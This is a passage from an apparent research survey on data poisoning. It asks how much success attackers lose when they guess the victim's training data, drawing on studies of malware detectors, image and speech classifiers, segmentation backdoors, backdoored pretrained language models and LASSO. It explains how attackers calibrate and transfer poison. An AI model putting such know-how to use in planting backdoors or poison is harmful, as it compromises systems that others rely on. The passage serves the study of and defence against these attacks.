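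Transfer also depends on model complexity, or how closely a model can fit its training data. Developers often limit complexity through regularization, a penalty during training that discourages large parameters. More complex models tend to have larger gradients, which makes them more vulnerable to attack. Demontis and colleagues warn that this comparison is valid only between models of the same type, such as two support vector machines with different penalties.

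The other is loss variability, which is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point when the attacker trains the surrogate on different samples from the same distribution:

V = average of (loss²) − (average of loss)²

The attacker searches for poison that produces a high loss. If the variability V is large, poison that looks promising may depend on peculiarities of one particular D̂ and do little on D. Complex surrogates usually have higher variability because they adapt to details of their training examples that another sample wouldn't share.

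### Which of these mattered for poisoning

Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates were best for evasion but not for poisoning, although on this theory one would expect them to be best for every kind of attack.

Researchers tried to raise the error rate of classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. Each classifier trained on 500 images, and the attacker used another 1,000 to compute the poison. The researchers added up to 125 poisoned images, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, and measured the error on 1,000 further images. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data. The surrogates were simple and complex versions of logistic regression, ridge classification, and support vector machines with either straight or curved boundaries. The victims also included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

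The best surrogate was generally one whose complexity matched the victim's. Such surrogates tended to have gradients better aligned with the victim's, and alignment correlated with how much of the damage survived the transfer. Simple versions of logistic regression and ridge classification were an exception, as they seemed to work better against linear victims of any complexity. Low variability mattered less than in evasion attacks, and for support vector machines, higher variability even went with better transfer. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss a poisoner tries to raise is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so there is less to gain from making it more stable.

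In some cases, poison made on a surrogate did more damage than poison made on the victim's own model. An attacker with full knowledge could have chosen the same poison, but gradient methods find a nearby local maximum of damage, which may not be the highest one. A smoother surrogate can lead the attacker past a low maximum to a higher one. A small gap between an informed attacker and a guessing one can therefore mean that the guess was good, or that the informed attacker made poor use of what they knew.

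The victims' capacity also affected how well the poison worked. Random forests were quite robust, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models can fit a few strange examples without changing how they classify anything else. Poison made on simple surrogates was also visibly more distorted than poison made on complex ones, which hardly differed from the original image.

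Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces. The classifiers had to tell one well-known person (530 images) from five others (758 images in total), and the training, validation and test sets had 300 images each. The main findings held, except that the complexity of the surrogate no longer made a clear difference. A statistical test comparing simple and complex surrogates had given p-values below 0.01 for all four types of classifier on digits, but on faces the p-values ranged from 0.11 to 0.75. With ten repetitions, a p-value of 0.75 is what you would get if one version won six times and the other four. They think the small training sets are probably responsible.

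These experiments are better evidence about surrogate models than about surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the training set, and in their evasion tests on digits they trained the surrogates on 5,900 images that the victim's model hadn't used. They don't specify whether the surrogates in the poisoning tests also had separate training data. If those surrogates shared the victim's data, the experiments show that poison transfers between different models trained on the same examples, but not that it transfers between datasets.

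### Comparing true and surrogate data directly

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) did make the comparison between datasets, in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* Feature selection means deciding which of the available measurements a model should use. A common method is LASSO, which fits a linear function f with weights w₁, …, w_d by minimising

average of ½(f(x) − y)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

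The second term penalises large weights and pushes many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO drops the corresponding features. Xiao and colleagues also tested ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and spreads them more evenly, and the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties.

The researchers tried to detect malware in PDF files by counting how often each of 114 keywords appeared in a file. They had 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones. They used the first 1,000 to choose the keywords and drew five training sets of 300 files from the rest, each with a test set of 5,000. To simulate an attacker without access to D, they drew five more sets of 300 files as D̂. With nearly 11,000 files to draw from, a random D̂ would share only a handful with D. This attacker knew the features and the selection method, as in the definition by Muñoz-González and colleagues.

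Adding 75 poisoned files, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error rate from about 2% to about 20%. Error rates for the other two methods rose slightly less. Xiao and colleagues found no substantial difference between attacks made with the true training set and those made with the surrogate set.

The same was true of the effect on feature selection. The researchers compared the most heavily weighted features before and after the attack, using an index that equals 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Two random selections of 30 features from 114 share about eight on average. Less than 5% poison was enough to reduce the overlap between LASSO's lists almost to this level.

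To check whether the attackers' knowledge mattered, Xiao and colleagues also copied random training examples and reversed their labels. This did far less damage, so the attacker without D did learn something useful from D̂, about as much as D itself would have provided.

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that poison made from a guess can work as well as poison made from the real training data, but the conditions favoured the attacker. D̂ had the right size, accurate labels, and files from exactly the same collection as D, and the attacker wanted to do general damage, which many different sets of poison can achieve. The results are also averages over only five runs, so a modest difference might not have shown up. LASSO may behave differently on other data, since Deng and colleagues later proved that it can resist data-oblivious attackers in some settings.

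### Why simple models and plentiful data favour the attacker

The nearest-mean classifier reduces its training data to two numbers. LASSO and ridge regression with a squared loss also depend on the training set only through averages: the average of each feature, the average product of each pair of features, and the average product of each feature with the label. With 114 features, that makes several thousand averages. Two training sets that agree on all of them produce the same model, and the same poison changes that model in the same way, even if the sets have no examples in common.

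Averages from two samples of the same distribution get closer as the samples grow. In the nearest-mean example, suppose the points in class B have a standard deviation of 2. Two samples of 90 would typically have means about 0.3 apart, so the attacker's error of 0.2 was not unusual. With 9,000 points in each sample, the typical gap is 0.03.

If the true class B is 100 times larger and the guess's errors are 10 times smaller, the attacker's means are −0.01 and 9.98. The attacker calculates that 2,214 poison points are enough, but the true data require 2,251. A safety margin of 1.7% would cover the difference, compared with 21% for the small dataset. More data don't reduce the proportion of poison needed, which is still about a fifth of all points labelled B. But they do make the attacker's calculation more reliable, and the victim can't prevent this by keeping its own sample secret.

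It is different for a model that depends on individual examples. Suppose the victim uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The attacker wants the target 4 labelled B and, to avoid suspicion, wants to place one poison point as far from 4 as possible. In the guess, the closest example to 4 is at 3.5, so a point at 4.4 with the label B would be closer and should work. But if D has an example of class A at 3.9, that example is closer still, and the attack fails. A larger sample doesn't solve this. As both datasets grow, the closest examples in each get nearer to the target, but one may still be several times nearer than the other. (An attacker who doesn't mind the risk can put the poison at exactly 4 and ignore D altogether.)

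Most models fall between these two. Regularization moves a model towards the nearest-mean end because it limits how much the model adapts to single examples, so a simple surrogate can work with a small guessed dataset. In the evasion experiments of Demontis and colleagues, simple surrogates trained on only 20% of the surrogate images (1,180 of 5,900) fooled the victims' models about as often as those trained on all of them. The same fraction may not be enough for poisoning, where the attacker has to predict the result of training as well as the behaviour of a finished model.

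Regularizing the victim's model has the opposite effect. It makes the model easier to imitate, but it also shortens g, so each poisoned example does less harm. In the digit experiments, more strongly regularized victims were more robust to an attacker with full knowledge. A developer therefore has little reason to choose a complicated model just to make it harder to predict, especially if the attacker can match its complexity.

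The attacker's data also have to come from a source like the victim's. Otherwise, collecting more only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong values. Suppose the attacker's 9,000 points come from a source whose true means are −0.1 and 9.8. The attacker calculates that 1,889 poison points are enough, but the attack needs 362 more, a margin of 19%. A million more points from that source would leave the margin at about 19%.

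## How much success is lost when the guess is incomplete or wrong

In the nearest-mean example, an attacker with a slightly wrong guess could make up for it with about a quarter more poison. On real systems, some attackers lost almost nothing by not having the true training set, while others lost more than half of their success. The loss depended on the victim's model, how much substitute data the attackers had, and whether they could tell that their own tests were misleading.

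### Four kinds of knowledge

In 2018 Suciu and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of different gaps in an attacker's knowledge. Their FAIL model lists four things an attacker may know or control:

- Features: which of the victim's measurements the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the victim's training method.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has. This is the guess D̂.
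- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The researchers limited one of these at a time and measured how well their own attack, StingRay, still worked. StingRay is a targeted attack with clean labels. For example, an attacker may want a malware detector to accept a malicious app. The attacker searches the guessed training data for harmless apps that resemble it and gives copies of them a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. Each copy still looks harmless, but training on the copies together leads the detector to associate those features with harmless apps. The attacker keeps adding copies and retraining a surrogate model until the surrogate classifies the malicious app as harmless or the budget runs out. If the surrogate still detects the app, the attacker plants nothing.

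An attack can therefore work on the surrogate and fail on the victim, or the other way round. Suciu and colleagues report three success rates, each as a share of all the targets they tried. The expected rate counts targets on which the attack fooled the surrogate. The achieved rate counts those on which it fooled both the surrogate and the victim. The potential rate counts those on which it would have fooled the victim if the attacker had gone ahead every time, regardless of the result on the surrogate.

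### A malware detector

One of the attacked models was Drebin, a linear classifier from 2014 that detects malicious Android apps. It uses 545,333 features, such as permissions and web addresses in the app's code. The researchers simulated 1,717 attacks, in which the attacker could add poison amounting to at most 0.5% of the training set.

| What the attacker had | Expected success | Achieved success | Potential success |
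|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, with all 85,148 training apps | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 of the victim's apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| 8,514 similar apps, none of them the victim's | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 43,865 similar apps, none of them the victim's | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| All the apps, but a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| All the apps, but only 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
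| All the apps, but only 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

In this experiment, an attacker who knew a tenth of the training apps succeeded 27% of the time, about half as often as one who knew them all. An attacker who had the same number of similar apps instead succeeded 21% of the time. With five times as many similar apps, the success rate was 29%, slightly higher than with a tenth of the real training apps.

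Missing features reduced the attacker's success far more than missing apps did. An attacker with every training app but only 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time. Such an attacker is missing much of what the detector learns from each app, so the surrogate model imitates the detector poorly no matter how many apps it trains on.

The surrogate erred in both directions. With 43,865 similar apps, the attacker expected to succeed on 36% of targets but succeeded on 29%. Attacking every target would have raised this to 39%, because the surrogate wrongly predicted that some attacks would fail. If failed attempts do the attacker little harm, an attacker with a mediocre guess may do better to attack even when the surrogate predicts failure.

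### Why a small sample makes the attacker overconfident

The attacker with 8,514 of the victim's apps expected a higher success rate than the attacker with all 85,148 did, but achieved a much lower one. Suciu and colleagues repeated this comparison for an attacker who could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, which make up about 40% of all features.

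| Apps the attacker knew | Expected success | Achieved success | Expected performance after poisoning | Actual performance after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 851 (1%) | 73% | 12% | 67% | 99% |
| 8,514 (10%) | 49% | 16% | 90% | 99% |
| 85,148 (100%) | 32% | 32% | 99% | 99% |

The last two columns give the detector's F1 score as a percentage of its score before the attack. F1 combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Attackers who knew less of the data had less success, although they expected more.

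Dilution probably explains much of this. When the attacker knew 851 apps, a successful attack used 50 poisoned apps on average. Those made up about one in 18 of the apps in the surrogate's training set, but only one in 1,700 in the victim's. The poison therefore influenced the surrogate far more than it could influence the victim.

The nearest-mean example shows the same effect. Class B has 90 points with a mean of 10, and the attacker needs 23 poison points to move the boundary past the target. Suppose the attacker has seen only nine of the 90 points, and their mean is also 10. Using the usual calculation, the attacker concludes that three poison points are enough. On the true data, three points move the boundary only from 5 to 4.84, short of the target at 4. The sample represents class B accurately, but the attack fails because the attacker mistakes the size of the sample for the size of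 D.

An attacker who knows roughly how large D is can correct for this by scaling up the poison. California requires developers of generative AI to publish the approximate number of data points in their training data, which helps an attacker make this correction. StingRay doesn't make it, and stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate and reached a minimum number of poisoned examples. An attacker who did make the correction may therefore lose less success than these experiments show.

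Scaling up wouldn't fix everything because, as Suciu and colleagues point out, a partial sample has gaps where the attacker has no examples but the victim does. Poison that exploits such a gap works on the surrogate because no real examples there counteract it, but on the victim's model it has to compete with correctly labeled examples. Attackers tend to find these gaps because they keep adjusting the poison until the surrogate gives the wrong answer.

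The attacker also overestimates the damage to the detector's overall performance. With 851 apps, the surrogate lost a third of its F1 score, but the victim's detector lost about 1%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice might therefore call off the attack unnecessarily. The researchers had switched off the part of StingRay that discards conspicuously harmful poison. Leaving it on might have reduced the surrogate's losses.

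### An image classifier

The same attack lost much less of its success against an image classifier. The researchers trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it misclassify 100 chosen images, for example by labeling a dog as a cat.

| What the attacker had | Expected success | Achieved success |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 training images | 78% | 70% |
| 35,000 of them | 73% | 68% |
| 80% of them plus similar images, 45,000 in total | 82% | 69% |
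| 80% of them plus similar images, 50,000 in total | 70% | 62% |

The victim's accuracy after the attack was 96–97% of what it had been before, regardless of what the attacker knew. Even the attacker with full knowledge was overoptimistic, because the software processed training examples in an unpredictable order and so produced a slightly different network each time. With 100 targets, a difference of two percentage points is not meaningful.

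The two experiments don't show that image classifiers are easier to poison with incomplete knowledge than malware detectors, because the image attacker always knew at least 70% of the training set, while the malware attacker knew 10% or none. The training method probably mattered too. The researchers delivered the poison in small batches to an image classifier they had already trained, so the poison's share of each batch didn't depend on how many other images the attacker knew about. They retrained the malware detector from scratch, which let the other 85,000 apps dilute the poison.

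In the last row of the table, the attacker had more images than in the row above but did worse. Suciu and colleagues suggest that this attacker was more likely to build poison from images the victim didn't have. A doctored image is more effective when the victim also trains on the original with the same label, because the two reinforce each other. This explanation is plausible and fits the malware results, but seven more failures in 100 could also be chance.

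Missing data did much more harm to an evasion attack that the researchers tested on handwritten digits. Its success fell from 80% to 18% when the attacker knew 70% of the training images. Evasion results are therefore a poor guide to how much success a poisoning attack loses when the attacker lacks some of the data.

These figures are out of date. The attack is from 2018, and the image network classified only 78% of its validation images correctly, far below what later networks achieve.

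### Surrounding the target

An attacker can design the poison to allow for a poor guess. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) attacked victims who reuse an existing network. The victim keeps most of the network fixed, uses it to convert each image into a list of features, and trains only the last layer, a linear classifier, on a small set of new images.

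Earlier attacks tried to give a poisoned image the same features as the target. Different networks produce different features, so a match on the surrogate often isn't a match on the victim's network. Zhu and colleagues instead place several poisoned images around the target in feature space. A linear classifier's score at any point inside the shape with these images at its corners is a weighted average of its scores at the corners. If it classifies every corner as a ship, it must also classify any point inside as a ship. The target only has to lie somewhere inside that shape, which leaves more room for error than an exact match.

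The attack used five altered pictures of ships to make the victim network classify a picture of a frog as a ship. The victim trained its last layer on 500 images, 1% of which were poisoned. When the surrogate networks were trained on the same images as the victim, the attack succeeded in nearly half of trials or more on most networks. The older matching method succeeded in less than half of trials on every network.

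Zhu and colleagues then trained the surrogates on 24,000 images and varied how many of those images the victim's network had also trained on. One victim network had trained on 24,000 images, half of which the attacker also had, another on 48,000 that included all of the attacker's, and a third on 24,000 entirely different images. The attack still worked with no overlap, including on networks with very different designs from the surrogates. In that case it transferred better to large networks than to small ones. The researchers think this is because large networks fit their training data more closely.

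In these tests, though, the attacker lacked only the data used to pretrain the fixed part of the network. The poison started from five ship images in the 500-image set on which the victim trained the last layer. The attack doesn't use the other 495 images, so not knowing them would make little difference. It relies on the victim fitting the poisoned images closely enough to classify them as ships. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can succeed without the pretraining data if the victim trains only a linear layer.

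When the victim retrained the whole network, poison designed for the last layer's features almost never worked. Retraining changed the features, so the target no longer lay among the poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues restored much of the success by surrounding the target with poisoned images in the features of several layers at once. The attack then succeeded more than 60% of the time when the victim's network had the same design as one of the attacker's surrogates. It still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to theirs.

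### More knowledge and less success

Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *VENOMAVE*, adapted the same geometry to speech recognition and tested it on victim systems trained from scratch. The victim system, which recognises spoken digits, cuts a recording into short frames, uses a neural network to classify each frame as part of some digit, and then looks for the most likely sequence of words. To make the system transcribe a particular recording of "eight" as "nine", the attacker has to change the classification of a whole series of frames. For each of these, the attack alters frames of a real "nine" in the training set until they surround the target frame.

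The attacker doesn't know how the victim's training will turn out, so the researchers trained several surrogate networks, added the current poison to their data, adjusted the poison and retrained the networks. They did this for 30 recordings. When the attacker knew the whole training set and poisoned 0.17% of it, the attack succeeded on 26 of them (86.67%).

To test an attacker with less knowledge, Aghakhani and colleagues split the 112 speakers in the training set into two halves and gave the attacker only the first.

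| What the victim trained on | Share of the victim's clean data that the attacker had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The second half of the speakers | None | 26 of 30 (86.67%) |
| All the speakers | 50% | 24 of 30 (80.0%) |

The attacker did as well with no voices in common with the victim's training set as with the full set, and slightly worse with half of it. The poison was the same, but the victim in the half-knowledge case had twice as much clean data, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that knowing the data hurt the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that competition from the extra clean data might explain the drop.

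Their other results make that plausible. When the attacker had full knowledge and poisoned about 0.10% of the data instead of 0.17%, the success rate fell to 77%, and at 0.04% it fell to 23%. Doubling the clean data halves the poison's share, so one would expect a drop of about a few points. To isolate the effect of overlap, the researchers would have had to change which recordings were in the victim's training set without changing its size. Zhu and colleagues' comparison using a victim with 48,000 images has the same problem, but comparing their two victims with 24,000 images is fairer.

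A gap of two recordings out of 30 is also too small to establish a difference. A true success rate anywhere between about 70% and 95% could easily produce 26 successes in 30. The result is good evidence that an attacker can succeed with zero overlap, but only weak evidence of how much the success rate falls.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. All the speakers came from one collection, recorded in a quiet room with a vocabulary of 11 words. The attacker had no recordings of the victim's speakers but had 56 others saying the same words under the same conditions. A real attacker might have recordings of telephone calls while the victim uses studio recordings.

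### Joining known examples to other data

An attacker who knows only part of the training data can fill the gaps with data from elsewhere. For example, someone who controls a few of the training images might download others like them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this kind of guess in *Poisoning the Pixels* to plant backdoors in semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. A self-driving car might use such a model to separate road, pavement, cars and pedestrians.

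The attacker knows the subset of training images they will poison and has a separate collection of similar street scenes. They train a surrogate model on both together, then use it to design the trigger and to choose which class to turn into which. Classes whose features are already similar, such as cars and road, are easier to make a model confuse. The attacker then adds the trigger to the images they control and changes the labels of the affected pixels.

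On a large set of driving images, the attacks had success rates of 91–98% across three models and four types of mistake, such as labeling a car as road. These rates seem to be measured per pixel, not per image, so they aren't directly comparable with those of the other studies. The models' performance on clean images stayed close to normal.

Zhang and colleagues' main results include no attacker with full knowledge for comparison, so these high rates don't show that the combined guess was nearly as good as D. The attack also didn't need a very good guess. Four trigger shapes, from a plain circle to a logo, gave success rates within about three percentage points of each other for each type of mistake. If almost any trigger works, an attacker with a poor surrogate will also choose one that works.

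The choice of classes mattered more. With road as the target class, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on cars but only 1% of the time on trains, which the researchers attribute to how rarely trains appear in the dataset. An attacker could estimate how common each class is in advance, without having the exact images. Surrogates with different designs also identified mostly the same pairs of classes as similar, with any two of the three models sharing at least 13 of their 20 closest pairs.

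### Data from the wrong place

In most of these experiments, the attacker's data come from the same collection as the victim's. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tests a larger mismatch. The attacker publishes a language model with a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data for a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. In one case the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning data, and in the other only data for a similar task from a different source, such as reviews from another website. With the researchers' best method, the trigger changed the classification of nearly every review in both cases.

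This attacker changes the model's parameters directly rather than the training data. The backdoor therefore has to survive the victim's training, whereas a data poisoner needs that training to create the backdoor. The result shows that data from another source can be good enough to predict how fine-tuning affects a backdoor, but it doesn't give a success rate for poisoned data.

### Wrong labels

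No published study seems to have tested how wrong labels in the guess affect a poisoning attack, but wrong labels are a realistic problem, particularly for attackers with an old copy of the data. Suciu and colleagues found an example when they checked whether their poisoned apps would keep the label "harmless". They submitted 19,632 of them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For 7,785 of them (40%), VirusTotal classified the original app as malicious, although the Drebin dataset listed it as harmless. The researchers think antivirus companies had probably learned to recognise those apps since the dataset's release. An attacker who relied on the old labels would have started from many apps that a victim with newer labels would consider malware.

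Wrong labels can make an attacker add too much poison or too little, as the nearest-mean example shows. Suppose each class has 90 points, with means of 0 and 10, and the attacker's copy mislabels nine typical points from each class as the other. The class means in that copy are then 1 and 9. The attacker calculates that 26 poison points are enough, and the true data require only 23, so the attack succeeds.

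If the errors affect only class B, so that nine of the 90 points labelled B are really typical class A points, the guess has means of 0 and 9. The attacker calculates that 12 points are enough, but on the true data they leave the boundary at 4.41, and the attack fails. In this classifier, errors that affect both classes equally partly cancel out, while errors in one direction mislead the attacker badly. Errors in outdated malware labels are one-sided, because antivirus companies more often discover that an app was malicious all along than that it was harmless. More complicated models might respond differently, and only experiments could show how much.

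### What an average leaves out

Most of these success rates are averages over a set of targets, so Xu and colleagues' objection to such averages applies to them. In the segmentation experiments, the difference in success rate between cars and trains was larger than any loss from missing data reported in this section. StingRay failed on half of its malware targets even with full knowledge, mostly because it ran out of budget. Suciu and colleagues suggest that some targets may be too far from the detector's boundary.

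Better knowledge of D can't help with targets on which any poison would work or none would. Suppose any poison would work on 40 of 100 targets and none would work on another 40. Knowledge of D can then make a difference only on the remaining 20. If an attacker with full knowledge succeeds on 60 of the 100 targets and an attacker with a poor guess succeeds on 50, the poor guess loses only 10% of all targets, but half of those on which knowledge could matter.

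An average can also stay almost the same while the outcomes for individual targets change. In the speech experiment, the attack succeeded on 26 of 30 recordings (87%) with no overlap and on 24 (80%) with half of the data known. If both conditions used the same 30 recordings, the outcome may have changed for as few as two of them or as many as ten. For an attacker who cares about one recording, whether its outcome changed matters more than the difference in the average.

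The choice of targets can make an attack look better or worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 targets, but every one was a frog that the attacker wanted classified as a ship. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared several poisoning attacks, including that one, under common conditions and found them highly sensitive to the test setup. Success changed with the size of the training set even when the poison's share stayed the same, and it tended to be lower when the attacker didn't know the victim's model. Poison made for one photograph of an object was much less likely to work on another photograph of it. Being wrong about the target or the model may therefore reduce an attacker's success more than having the wrong training examples.

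Each pair of success rates in the table comes from the same study, but comparisons between rows mean little because the studies differ in their victims, budgets and definitions of success.

| Study | What the attacker knew | What was missing or wrong | Success with full knowledge | Success with limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu and colleagues, malware | 10% of the training apps | The other 90% | 50% | 27% |
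| Suciu and colleagues, malware | 43,865 similar apps | All the true apps | 50% | 29% |
| Suciu and colleagues, images | 70% of the training images | The other 30% | 70% | 68% |
| Suciu and colleagues, images | 80% of the training images, plus similar ones | The other 20% | 70% | 62–69% |
| Zhu and colleagues, images | Similar images for training the surrogates | All the images behind the fixed part of the victim's network | About half or more on most networks | Still transferred, better to large networks |
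| Aghakhani and colleagues, speech | 56 other speakers | All the victim's speakers | 87% | 87% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, speech | Half of the victim's speakers | The other half, in a training set twice as large | 87% | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, street scenes | The images to be poisoned, plus similar ones | The rest of the training set | No comparison | 91–98% |
| Kurita and colleagues, text (poisoned parameters) | Data for a similar task | The victim's fine-tuning data | Nearly 100% on reviews | Nearly 100% on reviews |

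## When seeing the exact examples matters

In some experiments, an attacker with enough data from the right source did as well as one who had the victim's training set. Deng and colleagues proved that there is a case where this can't happen. In their comparison, the attacker without the training set still knows exactly what distribution it came from, so any disadvantage comes from not having the particular examples.

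### Two games

Deng and colleagues borrow a format from cryptography, in which the attacker plays against a challenger who stands in for the victim. Let Q be the distribution of the data, n the number of examples in the true training set D, and k the poison budget. The data-oblivious game has three steps:

1. The attacker, who knows Q, k and the learning algorithm, commits to a set P of k poisoned examples.
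2. The challenger draws n examples from Q to form D.
3. The challenger trains one model on D and another on D ∪ P. The attacker wins if the two models use different features.

In the data-aware game, the challenger draws D first and shows it to the attacker, who then chooses P. Everything else is the same.

An attacker may want to make an irrelevant feature look important because researchers often train models to learn which features matter. Deng and colleagues imagine a study that searches patients' records for the causes of a disease. A drug company might want an irrelevant measurement to appear among the causes to help it advertise a medicine.

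### How LASSO chooses features

Both games use LASSO, the feature-selection method that Xiao and colleagues attacked in 2015. It selects the features whose weights its penalty doesn't push to zero. Suppose each row of the data gives one patient's measurements x₁, …, x_d and the severity y of their disease, which depends on a few of the measurements plus random noise. Deng and colleagues use a version of LASSO that minimises the sum of the squared errors over all patients, plus 2λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

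To see when LASSO leaves a feature out, let r be a patient's residual, the part of y that the current model fails to predict. Each feature j then has a score:

sⱼ = sum over patients of xⱼ × r

The score sⱼ is far from zero if feature j would help explain the model's errors. Giving the feature a small weight t lowers the squared error by about 2t|sⱼ| and raises the penalty by 2λt, so LASSO leaves the feature out when |sⱼ| is less than λ.

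This makes it easy to calculate what a poisoned row does. Suppose the attacker adds a row with a 1 for an irrelevant feature j, zeros for all other features, and y = 1. The current model predicts 0 for this row, so the residual is 1 and sⱼ rises by 1. If λ is 120 and the feature's score is 90, the attacker needs 30 such rows to push it into the model. If the score is 0, the attacker needs 120. (For a feature with a negative score, the attacker uses y = −1.)

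### The theorem

Deng and colleagues prove that for any poison budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, there is a LASSO problem with these properties:

- On clean data, LASSO very probably selects exactly the right features.
- Every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most ε₁.
- Some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

For example, ε₁ can be 1% and ε₂ can be 99%, so the gap can be almost as large as possible. One can build such a problem by choosing the number of rows, the number of features, the spread of the measurements and the true weights. The measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

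The proof depends on what Deng and colleagues call unstable features. A feature is unstable for a given D if LASSO leaves it out but k poisoned rows could push it in. Irrelevant features have scores near zero on average, but if there are enough of them, a few will have scores close to λ by chance. The data-aware attacker looks through D, finds one of these and uses all k poisoned rows to push it in. The irrelevant features all have the same distribution, so knowing Q doesn't help an attacker guess which ones are unstable.

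For example, suppose there are 400 rows and 100,000 irrelevant features, whose scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 20. Again let λ be 120, and let the attacker add 40 rows. A feature is unstable if its score is at least 80 in either direction, which is four standard deviations from zero. Each feature has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being unstable, so D will have about six unstable features on average. It will have at least one 99.8% of the time, so a data-aware attacker nearly always wins. A data-oblivious attacker has to guess both a feature and the sign of its score, and wins about once in 32,000 attempts.

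Surrogate data are useless to this attacker because each surrogate dataset drawn from Q will have its own unstable features, unrelated to those in D.

### Why the attacker can't push every feature

A data-oblivious attacker might try to avoid guessing by pushing all the features at once. The rules of the game prevent this by requiring the absolute values of the entries in each poisoned row to add up to at most 1. An attacker who pushes two features has to split that total between them. In the example, 40 rows would then raise each score by only 20, and the chance that either feature gets in would fall to about 1 in 1.7 million. An attacker who pushes only one feature has a much better chance, but is still very unlikely to succeed.

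Without this limit, the attacker could put a 1 in every irrelevant column. Forty such rows would raise all 100,000 scores by 40, and some feature would cross the threshold about 96% of the time. The data-oblivious attacker would then do almost as well as the data-aware one.

Deng and colleagues aren't consistent about the limit. Their definition of the game and the main step of their proof restrict the sum of the entries, but some of their other definitions restrict only the largest entry, which would allow the attack on every column. They are right that some limit is necessary, since a single enormous row could otherwise overwhelm the data. They suggest that the victim could enforce one by shrinking large rows, but it is hard to see how this would work with a limit on the sum, because a typical genuine row in their own synthetic data is about 400,000 times the limit. A more natural rule,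 which only requires each measurement to be plausible, wouldn't stop the attacker from pushing every feature.

### Seeing part of the data

In further experiments, Deng and colleagues varied how much of D the attacker saw, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The attacker looked for the most unstable feature in the visible rows, and the researchers counted how many poisoned rows it took to push that feature into the model. An attacker who saw nothing picked a feature at random.

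The synthetic data had 300 rows and 500,000 features. On average over 30 random choices of the visible rows, an attacker who saw none of the rows needed many more poisoned rows than one who saw all of them, and the number needed fell gradually as the attacker saw more.

Deng and colleagues then used two real datasets. SMK contains measurements of 19,993 genes for each of 187 smokers, some with lung cancer. TOX, which concerns a heart disease, contains 5,748 gene measurements for each of 171 patients. Results on both were much like those on the synthetic data. Even an attacker who saw half the rows couldn't identify the most unstable feature. The researchers attribute this to noise in the data. They also report that on some data, an attacker who saw 20% of the rows did little better than one who saw none.

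On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature, the number of poisoned rows attackers needed fell faster as the share of the training data they could see grew. MNIST is less noisy, so a pixel that looks unstable in some of the images is more likely to be unstable in the rest.

The 400-row example shows why seeing half the data can help an attacker so little. The table is for an attacker who targets whichever feature has the most extreme score in the visible rows.

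| Share of D the attacker sees | Poisoned rows needed, on average | Chance that 40 rows are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.003% |
| 20% | 79 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 56 | 14% |
| 100% | 29 | 99.8% |

A feature that stands out in half the rows does so partly by luck, and on average the other half adds nothing to its score. An attacker who sees half of D usually picks a fairly weak feature but rarely one of the weakest. Seeing half the data helps greatly if the attacker can add 56 poisoned rows, but usually isn't enough with 40. The value of partial knowledge therefore depends on whether one measures the number of poisoned rows an attacker needs or the success rate with a fixed number of them.

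The experiments on real data probably exaggerate the gap. An attacker who knew the distribution of gene measurements could run LASSO on many practice datasets and see which genes it often comes close to selecting. Deng and colleagues describe this strategy, but their attacker with 0% of the data chose at random, so it had less knowledge than the data-oblivious attacker in the theorem. This makes no difference for the synthetic data, because its features are interchangeable.

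Xiao and colleagues found that surrogate data sufficed against LASSO. This is consistent with the discussion above, because their attacker wanted to do general damage and didn't need to find the one feature that a few rows could push into the model.

### Poisoning a classifier

A second theorem by Deng and colleagues covers indiscriminate poisoning. The victim must find a straight line through the origin that separates two classes of points, and every direction is equally likely to be the true one. If poison makes up a small share ε of the data, an attacker who sees the data can cause an error rate proportional to ε. An attacker who doesn't see it can cause an average error rate proportional only to ε². By the bounds in the proof, with 5% poison in a very large dataset, the first attacker can cause an error rate of at least 2.5%, and the second at most about 0.5%.

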